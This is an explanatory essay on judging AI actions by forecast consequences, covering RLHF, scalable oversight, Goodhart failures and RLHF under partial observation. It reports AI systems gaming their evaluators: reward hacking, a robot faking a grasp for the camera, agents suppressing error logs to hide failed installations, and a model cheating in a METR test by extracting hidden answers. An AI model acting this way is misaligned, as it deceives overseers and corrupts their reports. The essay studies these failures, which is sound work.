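# Evaluating AI systems by their consequences when the consequences are hard to observe

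## What it means to evaluate an AI by its expected consequences

People who build or use an AI system regularly have to decide whether something it did, or proposes to do, is good. For many tasks, that depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether a treatment plan helps the patient or whether a change to a program still works next year. Usually nobody can wait to see all the consequences before deciding. So an evaluator (a person, a team, or a team with AI assistants) estimates how good the consequences will be, and the developer uses that estimate to train the system or to decide what it may do. This method is only as good as the estimates, which can be wrong in several quite different ways.

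### The training loop

The estimates enter an AI system through a loop. The system receives a situation and produces an action, such as a move in a game, a paragraph of text or a command on a computer. A person or a program scores the action. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. This loop often repeats many thousands of times. Machine-learning researchers call the process reinforcement learning and the score the reward. No step in the loop checks whether the score matches the action's actual consequences, so if people give high scores to confident wrong answers, training makes such answers more common. A developer can also use scores without training, for example by having the system produce ten candidate actions and carrying out the one that scores best.

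For language models, the best-known version of the loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It then scores new responses in people's place to keep down the cost of human input, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The usual formula appears in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025): P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given the prompt x, depends only on the gap between their reward model scores r, which the logistic function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Finally, developers train the language model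 to get high scores from the reward model, sometimes collecting fresh comparisons along the way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the field grew from this recipe into today's broader set of post-training techniques. The reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and people can prefer a response that later turns out badly.

### Outcomes that someone measures and outcomes that someone judges

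How much this matters depends on the task. It hardly matters in chess because, as Jan Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to fellow researchers, nobody has to understand a player's strategy to see who won. A few lines of code can score the system by the result, whatever legal moves it played. It matters more for a policy memo that advises a city to redraw its bus routes. A reader can tell whether the memo is clear and its sums add up, but has to guess whether the new routes would get people to work faster in five years' time, which is the memo's purpose. Leike's own example of a hard task is economic policy, where he doubts that anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

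Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by what can produce the training signal. A program can produce it for the game of Go, and a person can produce it for driving "well". They call tasks such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale" because a single person can neither do them nor take in enough of what is going on to judge an AI that does.

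Evaluators can replace a judged outcome with something they can count, but they still have to judge whether the count reflects the outcome. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may correlate reasonably well with long-term benefit to society. An agent trained hard to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing what people wanted. So even if reported satisfaction tracks benefit to society at first, it may stop doing so once a system starts optimising it.

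### True value and score

As a running example, suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its network defences. The agent reads traffic logs and proposes configuration changes, such as blocking a range of addresses, closing a port, or restricting which machines may communicate with each other. A security team scores each proposal. Some consequences appear within minutes, as when a branch office loses access to its files. Others take a year to appear. Some are never discovered, because a break-in that a change prevented leaves no record, and a careful intruder tries not to leave one.

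The *true value* of an action a, written V(a), is how good its actual consequences are by the standards the evaluator would apply with full information. The *score*, S(a), is the evaluator's estimate of V(a), and it is the quantity that training or selection then pushes up. V(a) is therefore the opinion the team would hold of the change if they knew everything that followed from it, including the intruder whom nobody noticed, rather than the opinion they hold now.

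An estimate of this kind joins a prediction to a value judgement. In the simplest formal version,

S(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o | a) is the probability the evaluator gives to outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) is how good the evaluator thinks that outcome would be. Say the agent proposes to close a port that suppliers use for remote maintenance, and the team measures everything against leaving the port open. The team believes the change will cut the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 2%, and it puts the cost of a break-in at 1,000 points, so the benefit comes to 30 points. It also sees a one-in-ten chance of locking out a supplier for a day, at a cost of 20 points, which takes off 2. The score is 28.

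Now suppose that attackers hardly ever use that port, and the real reduction is a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit shrinks to 1 point, and the change does slight harm on average because the team's forecast was wrong, even though its values were right. The team could also forecast correctly but get the values wrong. If a day's lockout really does 500 points of harm, because the supplier services medical equipment, then the expected result is 30 − 50 = −20.

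Luck also matters. Even a perfect forecaster's score will differ from V(a) on a single occasion, because a sensible change may happen to come just before a break-in by some other route, and a careless change may come before a year without a break-in. One bad result is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement. We should instead judge an evaluator by whether its scores *track* consequences, meaning roughly that choosing actions by S also chooses actions with high V.

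### Why the reward has to contain a forecast

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2018 paper, has argued that letting an agent act, waiting to see how things turn out, and using the outcome as the reward fails even in theory for the long term. This would be a reason to have someone estimate the consequences instead.

He argues that somebody who cares only about human happiness still has reason to want basic science done, because it may one day improve cancer treatment. But a reinforcement learner rewarded for human happiness would have trouble learning this, because it learns by acting, getting the result and adjusting, over a great many rounds. If the result comes 40 years after the action, each round takes 40 years, and extra computing power does not shorten the wait. Even a delay of a few years is a serious problem. Christiano and colleagues note that people could judge economic policy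 by watching growth over several years, but that such feedback is "very slow to learn from".

So the reward has to reflect the evaluator's expectations about the long term, and Christiano sees no other real option. The evaluator can still use early evidence, but has to forecast whatever happens after the last available log. The company can install a change, watch the network for a week, and give the team that week's logs before it scores anything. Any data that could have gone into training can go to the evaluator instead. Choosing whether to ask for the score before or after such results come in has its own dangers. The team can also use old records. If other companies closed the same port ten years ago, the team can look up what happened to them, but someone still has to decide whether those networks were enough like this one.

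The drawback is that the evaluator's competence limits the learner's. If the team cannot tell a change that will matter in three years from one that won't, both get the same score, and training gives the agent no incentive to use whatever it may know about the difference.

This limit is less severe for at least some tasks. Leike defends the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once someone points to the line, and people who could not build a smartphone can still choose a good one. By the same reasoning, the agent may propose changes the team would never have thought of, as long as the team can recognise them as good. Leike grants that there are exceptions, such as handwriting, where signing your name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. Long-run consequences look closer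 to this exception, because nobody can try out the state of a network three years from now the way a buyer can try out a phone.

### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Long forecasts are noisy, and the noise matters most when the evaluator scores each action separately. Christiano gives the example of estimating how a cup of coffee affects Alice's life by estimating how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it, doing the same for if she does not, and subtracting. Each estimate has to account for her job, her health and everything else that affects her happiness. If each is typically off by 10 points, independently of the other, and the coffee makes a difference of a hundredth of a point, the result will typically be off by about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2), which makes it almost pure noise.

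A sensible person would ask what the coffee changes, perhaps a more alert afternoon and a worse night's sleep, and leave out the rest of Alice's life because it is the same whether or not she drinks it.

Christiano therefore suggests that the evaluator compare actions. Let C(a, a′) be how much better action a is than action a′, with C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′), so that swapping the actions only flips the sign. He hopes, but does not claim to have shown, that the error in C depends on how far apart the two actions are and not on the size of each action's total value. This seems plausible for the network. The team can choose between two firewall rules that differ in a single range of addresses by examining that range, whereas scoring one rule from scratch would require an opinion on the company's whole security.

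Comparisons also work better when people's preferences are inconsistent. If a team prefers rule A to rule B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores will fit its preferences. Christiano handles this with a game in which two agents each propose an action and receive C(a, a′) and C(a′, a), so that one gains exactly what the other loses. At equilibrium, neither agent does anything that is unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. This guarantee is fairly modest, but it does not require the evaluator to be consistent. RLHF as developers usually practise it loses this advantage, because the reward model turns people's comparisons into one score per response.

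The company can usually carry out only one of the two actions, so the team sees a week of rule A but still has to imagine the same week under rule B, which reintroduces some of the noise. A comparison also only ranks the proposals, so when both are harmful, the less harmful one ranks first unless "change nothing" is among the options.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers discuss the problem of supplying good enough scores under the name *scalable oversight*, and the meaning of the name has shifted since 2016.

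*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers how to train a system when human attention is scarce. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants it to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the result. The user can't do this for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These can miss a mess under the rug that a thorough evaluation would find. The remedy that the paper develops furthest is to combine a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and to have the system learn when the quick ones are reliable. As a first experiment, the paper proposes giving the reward on a random 10% of training episodes, to see whether a system could learn nearly as quickly as with all of them. The paper assumes throughout that the thorough evaluation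 gives the right answer.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". In the terms introduced above, the 2016 problem assumes an S that stays close to V but is hard to obtain often enough. When a system outperforms its judges, there may be no such S, even with a few more hours of inspection. Evaluating a larger share of the actions helps with the shortage of attention but does little for an evaluator who is less capable than the system.

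Today "scalable oversight" usually means methods for judging an AI's actions reliably even when the AI is more capable than the people judging it, for instance by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term in this sense and cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. This sense was already present in 2018, in the phrase "beyond human scale", but many authors credit it to the 2016 paper, which addresses a rather different problem. Bowman and his co-authors cite that paper for supervision that stays effective past human level, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it for supervising systems that may exceed their evaluators.

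Attention is still in short supply. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols, in the later sense, in production. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code, and argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The company with the network agent could run into both problems in the same week. If the agent proposes 4,000 changes a day, the team falls behind even when every one is simple. If a single change has effects that only the agent can work out, the team may still be unable to score it after a month of study.

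## When a judgement tracks consequences

Training a useful AI system doesn't require perfect scores. Some large errors in the score S(a) do little harm, but errors that look negligible in a test can still ruin the training. How much harm an error does depends on how closely the score has to track the true value V(a), and on how hard the AI or its training searches for high scores.

### Three strengths of tracking

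The most demanding standard is *full agreement*, which requires that S(a) > S(a′) exactly when V(a) > V(a′) for every pair of possible actions a and a′. An agent that maximises such a score also maximises true value, however hard it searches. Outside games and similar tasks, no evaluator can meet this standard, because V(a) depends on everything that follows from the action, including luck.

*Average accuracy* is much weaker. It requires only that the errors S(a) − V(a) average to zero over the actions the system ordinarily proposes. A company can check this, at least roughly, by comparing a sample of old scores with what happened afterwards. However, training changes which actions the system proposes. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the network agent's proposals happens to switch off some of the logging, and the security team, seeing fewer alarms, overrates each of these by 50 points. These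 errors add only 0.05 points to the average error, which an audit would probably miss. But training makes high-scoring actions more common, and if the agent ends up proposing only actions that switch off logging, the average error will be 50 points.

Christiano's standard, *adequate oversight*, asks for less than full agreement and more than average accuracy. The score should be right "for all that the agent can tell", so that if two actions get the same score, the agent cannot predict which of them is really better. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short wiki article, states the requirement more formally: the score should be an "efficient estimate" of the true value relative to the agent. We can write this as

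E[V(a) | everything the agent knows] = S(a).

A judgement that tracks consequences can be compared to a stock price in an efficient market. The price can turn out to be badly wrong, but no trader can tell beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

Training needs this standard because it is meant to make the agent use what it knows. If the team gives a good proposal and a useless one the same score, training gives the agent no reason to use its knowledge of the difference. If the useless one scores even a point higher, training pushes the agent towards it. Neither can happen when the score is an efficient estimate, because the action the agent expects to score highest is also the one it expects to be most valuable.

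Oversight can be adequate even when the team doesn't know a lot of things. The team may not know whether attackers will still use a certain port in three years, and this doesn't harm the agent's incentives as long as the agent doesn't know either. But the same team, scoring the same way, can be adequate for last year's agent and inadequate for this year's, because the new agent knows things the old one didn't.

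An evaluator that is smarter than the agent may still be unable to judge the agent's work. Arbital gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The agent solves the puzzle and hands in part of its solution, which is valuable only if it fits some complete solution. The agent knows whether it does because it solved the whole puzzle. The evaluator can find complete solutions of its own, but most of them will not match the part it received, so it may be unable to tell whether that part is any good.

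Adequacy is hardest to maintain when something is searching for actions that the evaluator overrates. An agent that can predict the team's mistakes can look for a proposal that exploits one, and can then tell that the proposal is worse than its score. But an agent can also come to propose overrated actions without planning to, because training tries many actions and reinforces those that score well, including those that score well by mistake. The agent may then be unable to tell that the team overrates them, and reading its reasoning for signs of deceit would reveal nothing. The evaluator therefore has to be adequate relative to every action that the agent or the training process can find, including overrated actions that the agent could not identify.

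### Picking the best of many

Even a search that uses no information about the evaluator's errors tends to select actions that the evaluator overrates. Suppose the agent generates many candidate actions and the company carries out the one with the highest score. Each action's score is S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the scoring error. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

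The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is on average about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since V and X vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

E[V | S = s] = s/2.

The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points are error. The same calculation for smaller and larger searches gives the following averages.

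| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The scores in this example fully meet the standard of average accuracy, but the evaluator overrates the winner by more as the search widens. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates the oil under a field is likely to buy it.

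This is disappointing for the company but not dangerous. The winner is still far better than a random candidate, and a wider search finds better actions. If the team knows how large its errors usually are, it can halve every score, which corrects the overestimate on average without changing which candidate wins. Noisier scoring makes the search less useful but not harmful. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 10 and is worth about 1.

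### When the errors have heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. Under a normal distribution, an error of 6 is about 700,000 times rarer than an error of 3. A true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6, so a candidate that scores 6 is probably both fairly good and fairly lucky.

For many quantities, extreme values do not become rare so quickly. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally, if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. An example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, under which doubling a large error makes it only about 16 times rarer. If the scoring error follows this distribution and V is still normal, an action that scores 100 is most likely an ordinary action with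 an error of about 100. Beyond a certain point, a higher score is therefore evidence of a worse action. The expected true value is about 1.0 at a score of 3, 0.4 at a score of 10, and 0.04 at a score of 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent of V and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

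E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

An evaluator who accepts only actions with extremely high scores can end up with actions that are no better on average than ones picked at random. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value, V, has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit as the evaluator raises the score required.

Developers who use RLHF usually have a safeguard against unreliable scores. They train the model to maximise

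E[S] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model they started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the two have moved apart. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original will stay among outputs that the reward model can judge. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail too when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the original model, the chance of a score above t is about 1/t³, so that a score above a million turns up once in 10¹⁸ outputs. Now let the new model produce such an output once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by at least 100, while the KL divergence comes to only about 0.003. The model is almost as close to the original as it could be, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it is no more useful.

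Capping the scores rules out this particular failure, but it can hide important differences when the true value is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Capping its reward would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Network security seems similar, since one disastrous break-in can outweigh years of small savings, but under a capped score the disaster would count as only moderately bad.

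Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, have heavy-tailed errors. They examined the scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of over 13, which is a very small gain for such a large divergence. Catastrophic failure from heavy-tailed errors therefore seems unlikely for those two models. However, the evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer the errors from the scores, and they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

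### Overoptimisation

The reassuring theorems require both light tails and an error that is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value, and selection still fails. V is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error at all. This could describe a team that recognises excellent and terrible proposals at once but judges the mediocre ones erratically. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre proposals with lucky errors, and the true value of the selected actions levels off, however high the scores go. (The paper puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, since selection still favours the upper end of the mediocre range, but the conclusion is the same.)

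Some kind of dependence would also explain an earlier finding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that when developers train a model too hard against a small reward model, its performance on the true objective starts to fall. They called this *overoptimisation*. Independent errors with light tails should not produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, though they allow that the cause could be heavier tails than they managed to detect.

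Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents often got higher scores but lower true reward than less capable ones, according to a passage quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). We should expect this if a scoring method's adequacy depends on the agent being scored, because a more capable agent finds errors in the scoring that a weaker one would miss.

### Values that the score leaves out

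An evaluator can also measure everything in the score perfectly and still get bad results if the score leaves out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case with a model in which people care about a set of features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

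Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

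Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below 0. The overall value is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards the two features it is rewarded for, the overall value rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four features are at 5. But the score can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The score has risen from 2 to 14.1, while the overall value has fallen to 14.1, below the initial 16.

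The general result is that if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase something in the score, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

How much damage this does depends on how bad the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show exactly when the loss can become arbitrarily large whichever features the designers leave out. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue adds less value and requires giving up more of everything else.

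The theorem is about optimisation that never stops, so it does not show that incomplete scores are useless. In the example, the incomplete score worked well until all four features reached 5, and a designer who stopped there would have got a good result. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two solutions. If the agent can hold every omitted feature constant, then any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. But the agent must then avoid affecting a large number of things that nobody has listed for it. Alternatively, people can keep revising the score so that it rewards whichever features currently add the most value per unit of resources, and revise it or stop before that changes. In the example, they would start with revenue and engagement quality, as the designers did, and stop when all four features were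 equal. This works only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also know the state of the omitted features, some of which they left out because they were hard to measure.

In the network example, if a team counted only break-ins, its agent would close one port after another. Break-ins would fall, as the score predicted, but people could do less work on the network, and more accurate forecasts of break-ins would not prevent that.

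### A score that depends on how cheating counts

How evaluators treat exploits can change a score enormously. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could do software work. Its usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the system can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

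The model often cheated, which METR defines as improving its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended on how METR counted those attempts.

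| How cheating attempts count | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. The middle figure is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

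Counting cheating as failure is sensible if we want to know whether a system can do the work as intended. But even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheating it missed would have counted as honest success. This matters more when a developer uses such a score for training, because penalising only the exploits it detects favours undetected exploits as well as honest solutions. METR has a related concern that if later models show far fewer visible faults, they could be behaving better or could have learned to evade detection.

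### What tracking requires

The following conditions must hold for a score to keep tracking consequences while an AI system searches for high scores. They can have exceptions, as long as neither the agent nor its training can find one that raises the score.

1. **The evaluator sees the relevant results.** If a change to the network can switch off an alarm, a quiet week of logs may mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it.
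2. **The evaluator understands the action.** Complete logs are of little use to a team that cannot work out what a configuration change does, when the agent can.
3. **The action does not sway the evaluator.** A proposal should get a high score because it will work, and a persuasive description of a useless proposal should not raise its score.
4. **The evaluator learns of its errors in time.** A team that discovers a mistake after a week can correct the score and retrain the agent. It may have no such chance if the first sign of the mistake is a break-in that destroys the company's records.
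5. **The score counts everything that matters.** Otherwise the agent can trade away whatever the score leaves out, even if the evaluator sees and understands all of it.

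## Consequences the evaluator cannot see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

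This repair took little work, but it was possible only because somebody had noticed the trick. An AI agent that installs software or edits a large program may do thousands of things that nobody watches, and the user may see only a short log at the end. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research published up to August 2026 and found better evidence that agents can act through new tools than that anyone can independently verify what the agents did.

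### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model RLHF under *partial observation*, which means that the evaluator sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. Let s be the full sequence of events while the agent works, and let O(s) be the part that the evaluator sees, such as a log. Different sequences can produce the same log. The evaluator therefore forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability they give to each possible sequence s′ after reading the log, and rates the log by the average value of those sequences:

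S(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · V(s′).

The chance that the evaluator prefers one log to another depends on these scores in the same way as in ordinary RLHF. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns S up to a constant. It would learn V if the evaluator saw everything. Training therefore maximises how good the agent's work looks to the evaluator, given what they can see and what they believe.

Lang and colleagues call their assumptions about the evaluator optimistic. Real people do not average over every possible explanation of a log, and their choices are less consistent than the assumptions require. The failures described below would occur even with an evaluator who met those assumptions.

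The evaluator does not know exactly how the agent currently behaves. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew this and reasoned perfectly, the average score would equal the average true value, however little of the work was visible. For example, an evaluator who knows that an agent hides every failure will not be reassured by a log without errors. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so the evaluator's beliefs about it may become outdated.

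### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can err in either direction. The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, S(s) − V(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, V(s) − S(s)).

A *policy*, written π, is an agent's way of choosing actions. V(π), S(π), E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages over everything that happens when the agent follows π. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

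A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher score than the reference policy. The agent gets a better rating while leading the evaluator to overestimate its work. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value. The agent corrects the evaluator's unfairly low opinion of its work, but achieves less as a result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If the student describes last week's work for the whole hour, the advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

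The main theorem assumes that the evaluator compares logs as described above, that a given sequence of events always produces the same log, and that the developer uses standard RLHF with unlimited data. If the policy that RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not one that RLHF would select, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one.

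The proof is short. For any policy,

S(π) − V(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π),

because a sequence can look better than it is or worse than it is, but not both. The selected policy has a higher score than the optimal policy and a lower true value, so the left-hand side is larger for the selected policy. The right-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher score is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification.

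The theorem gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong or how much harm results. If the policy that looks best to the evaluator is also the best, the evaluator's partial view does no harm.

### An installation that may fail silently

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that sets up a computer. It earns 1 point for installing a graphics card's drivers. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The agent gains another 10 points if the CUDA installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails.

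The agent can also install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. A success still appears in the log but a failure does not, so after a failure the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure is worth r points less than an open one, where r = 1.

Now suppose the evaluator reads a log that mentions only the drivers and assigns probability h to a hidden failure. The log scores 1 point if the agent stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so its expected score is 1 − 6h. An openly logged failure scores −4, so hiding a failure scores worse than logging it only when h is above 5/6, or about 83%. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, here 1 point. If r were 45, a suspicion of just over 10% would be enough. The chance that the installation succeeds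 does not affect the threshold, since the two ways of installing differ only when it fails.

The table shows what happens in two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator's suspicion h is 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and h is 90%.

| Policy | True value, first case | Score, first case | True value, second case | Score, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
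| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that suppresses errors, and the evaluator overrates that policy by 1.5 points. This is deceptive inflation, and it happens even though the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not.

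The second evaluator is suspicious enough that hiding errors doesn't improve the agent's score. But the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and stopping looks like a hidden failure. Training instead selects overjustification: the agent installs CUDA openly, which is 3.5 points worse than stopping, because the log proves that it hid nothing. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but no level of suspicion will make training select it. Installing with errors suppressed always scores higher, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it fails and a visible success when it works.

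In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only failures. The agent can ask for a longer log that also records success, but the evaluator finds the longer log a nuisance. Suppose a success is worth 5 points, or 4 with the longer log, a failure loses 1, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing NumPy is then worth an average of 2 points with the default log and 1.5 with the longer one, while skipping it is worth 0.

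Let t be the probability the evaluator assigns to a quiet success when a log has no message about NumPy. Skipping NumPy always produces such a log, so it scores 5t. The default installation produces such a log half the time and a visible failure the other half, so it scores 2.5t − 0.5, which is always less than 5t. Training therefore never selects the default installation, even though it is the best policy. It selects the policy that skips the work if t is above 30% and the one with the long log if t is below 30%.

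Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated evaluator. The results matched the predicted thresholds exactly for CUDA and with four exceptions for NumPy.

Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no rule for comparing logs lets the evaluator avoid these problems. Suppose action C is best and action B is bad, but B's result always looks the same as C's usual result. Action A leads to a mediocre result that looks different, and C occasionally leads to that result too. If the evaluator favours logs that look like B's, training selects B, because B produces them every time. If the evaluator favours logs that look like A's, training selects A.

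### Values that the ratings cannot reveal

Standard RLHF makes the problem worse by assuming the evaluator saw everything. A developer who knew what the evaluator saw and believed could try to infer the evaluator's values from the ratings.

Lang and colleagues ask how far this could succeed with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. In their model, each state of the computer is worth some number of points, and the value of a sequence is the sum over its states. Suppose we change the values of some sequences by amounts D(s). The evaluator's choices stay exactly the same if

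Σ B(s | o) · D(s) = 0 for every possible log o,

because the changes then cancel out in every rating. The ratings therefore identify the true values only up to a constant and any such change that could result from assigning different points to the states. Lang and colleagues call the set of these remaining changes the *ambiguity*.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, a developer can learn from the ratings only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 points on average. Each is actually worth 10, but the ratings would be the same if a success were worth 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. A developer who inferred the values 0 and 20 would train the agent to suppress errors, and further comparisons of the same logs could not correct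 the mistake.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The developer can calculate the value of a quiet success from the rating of a log without a NumPy message, because the other logs show the value of every other state. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that models the evaluator's partial view, again using a simulated evaluator and r = 1.

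| Setting | Policy from standard RLHF | Policy when training models the partial view |
|---|---|---|
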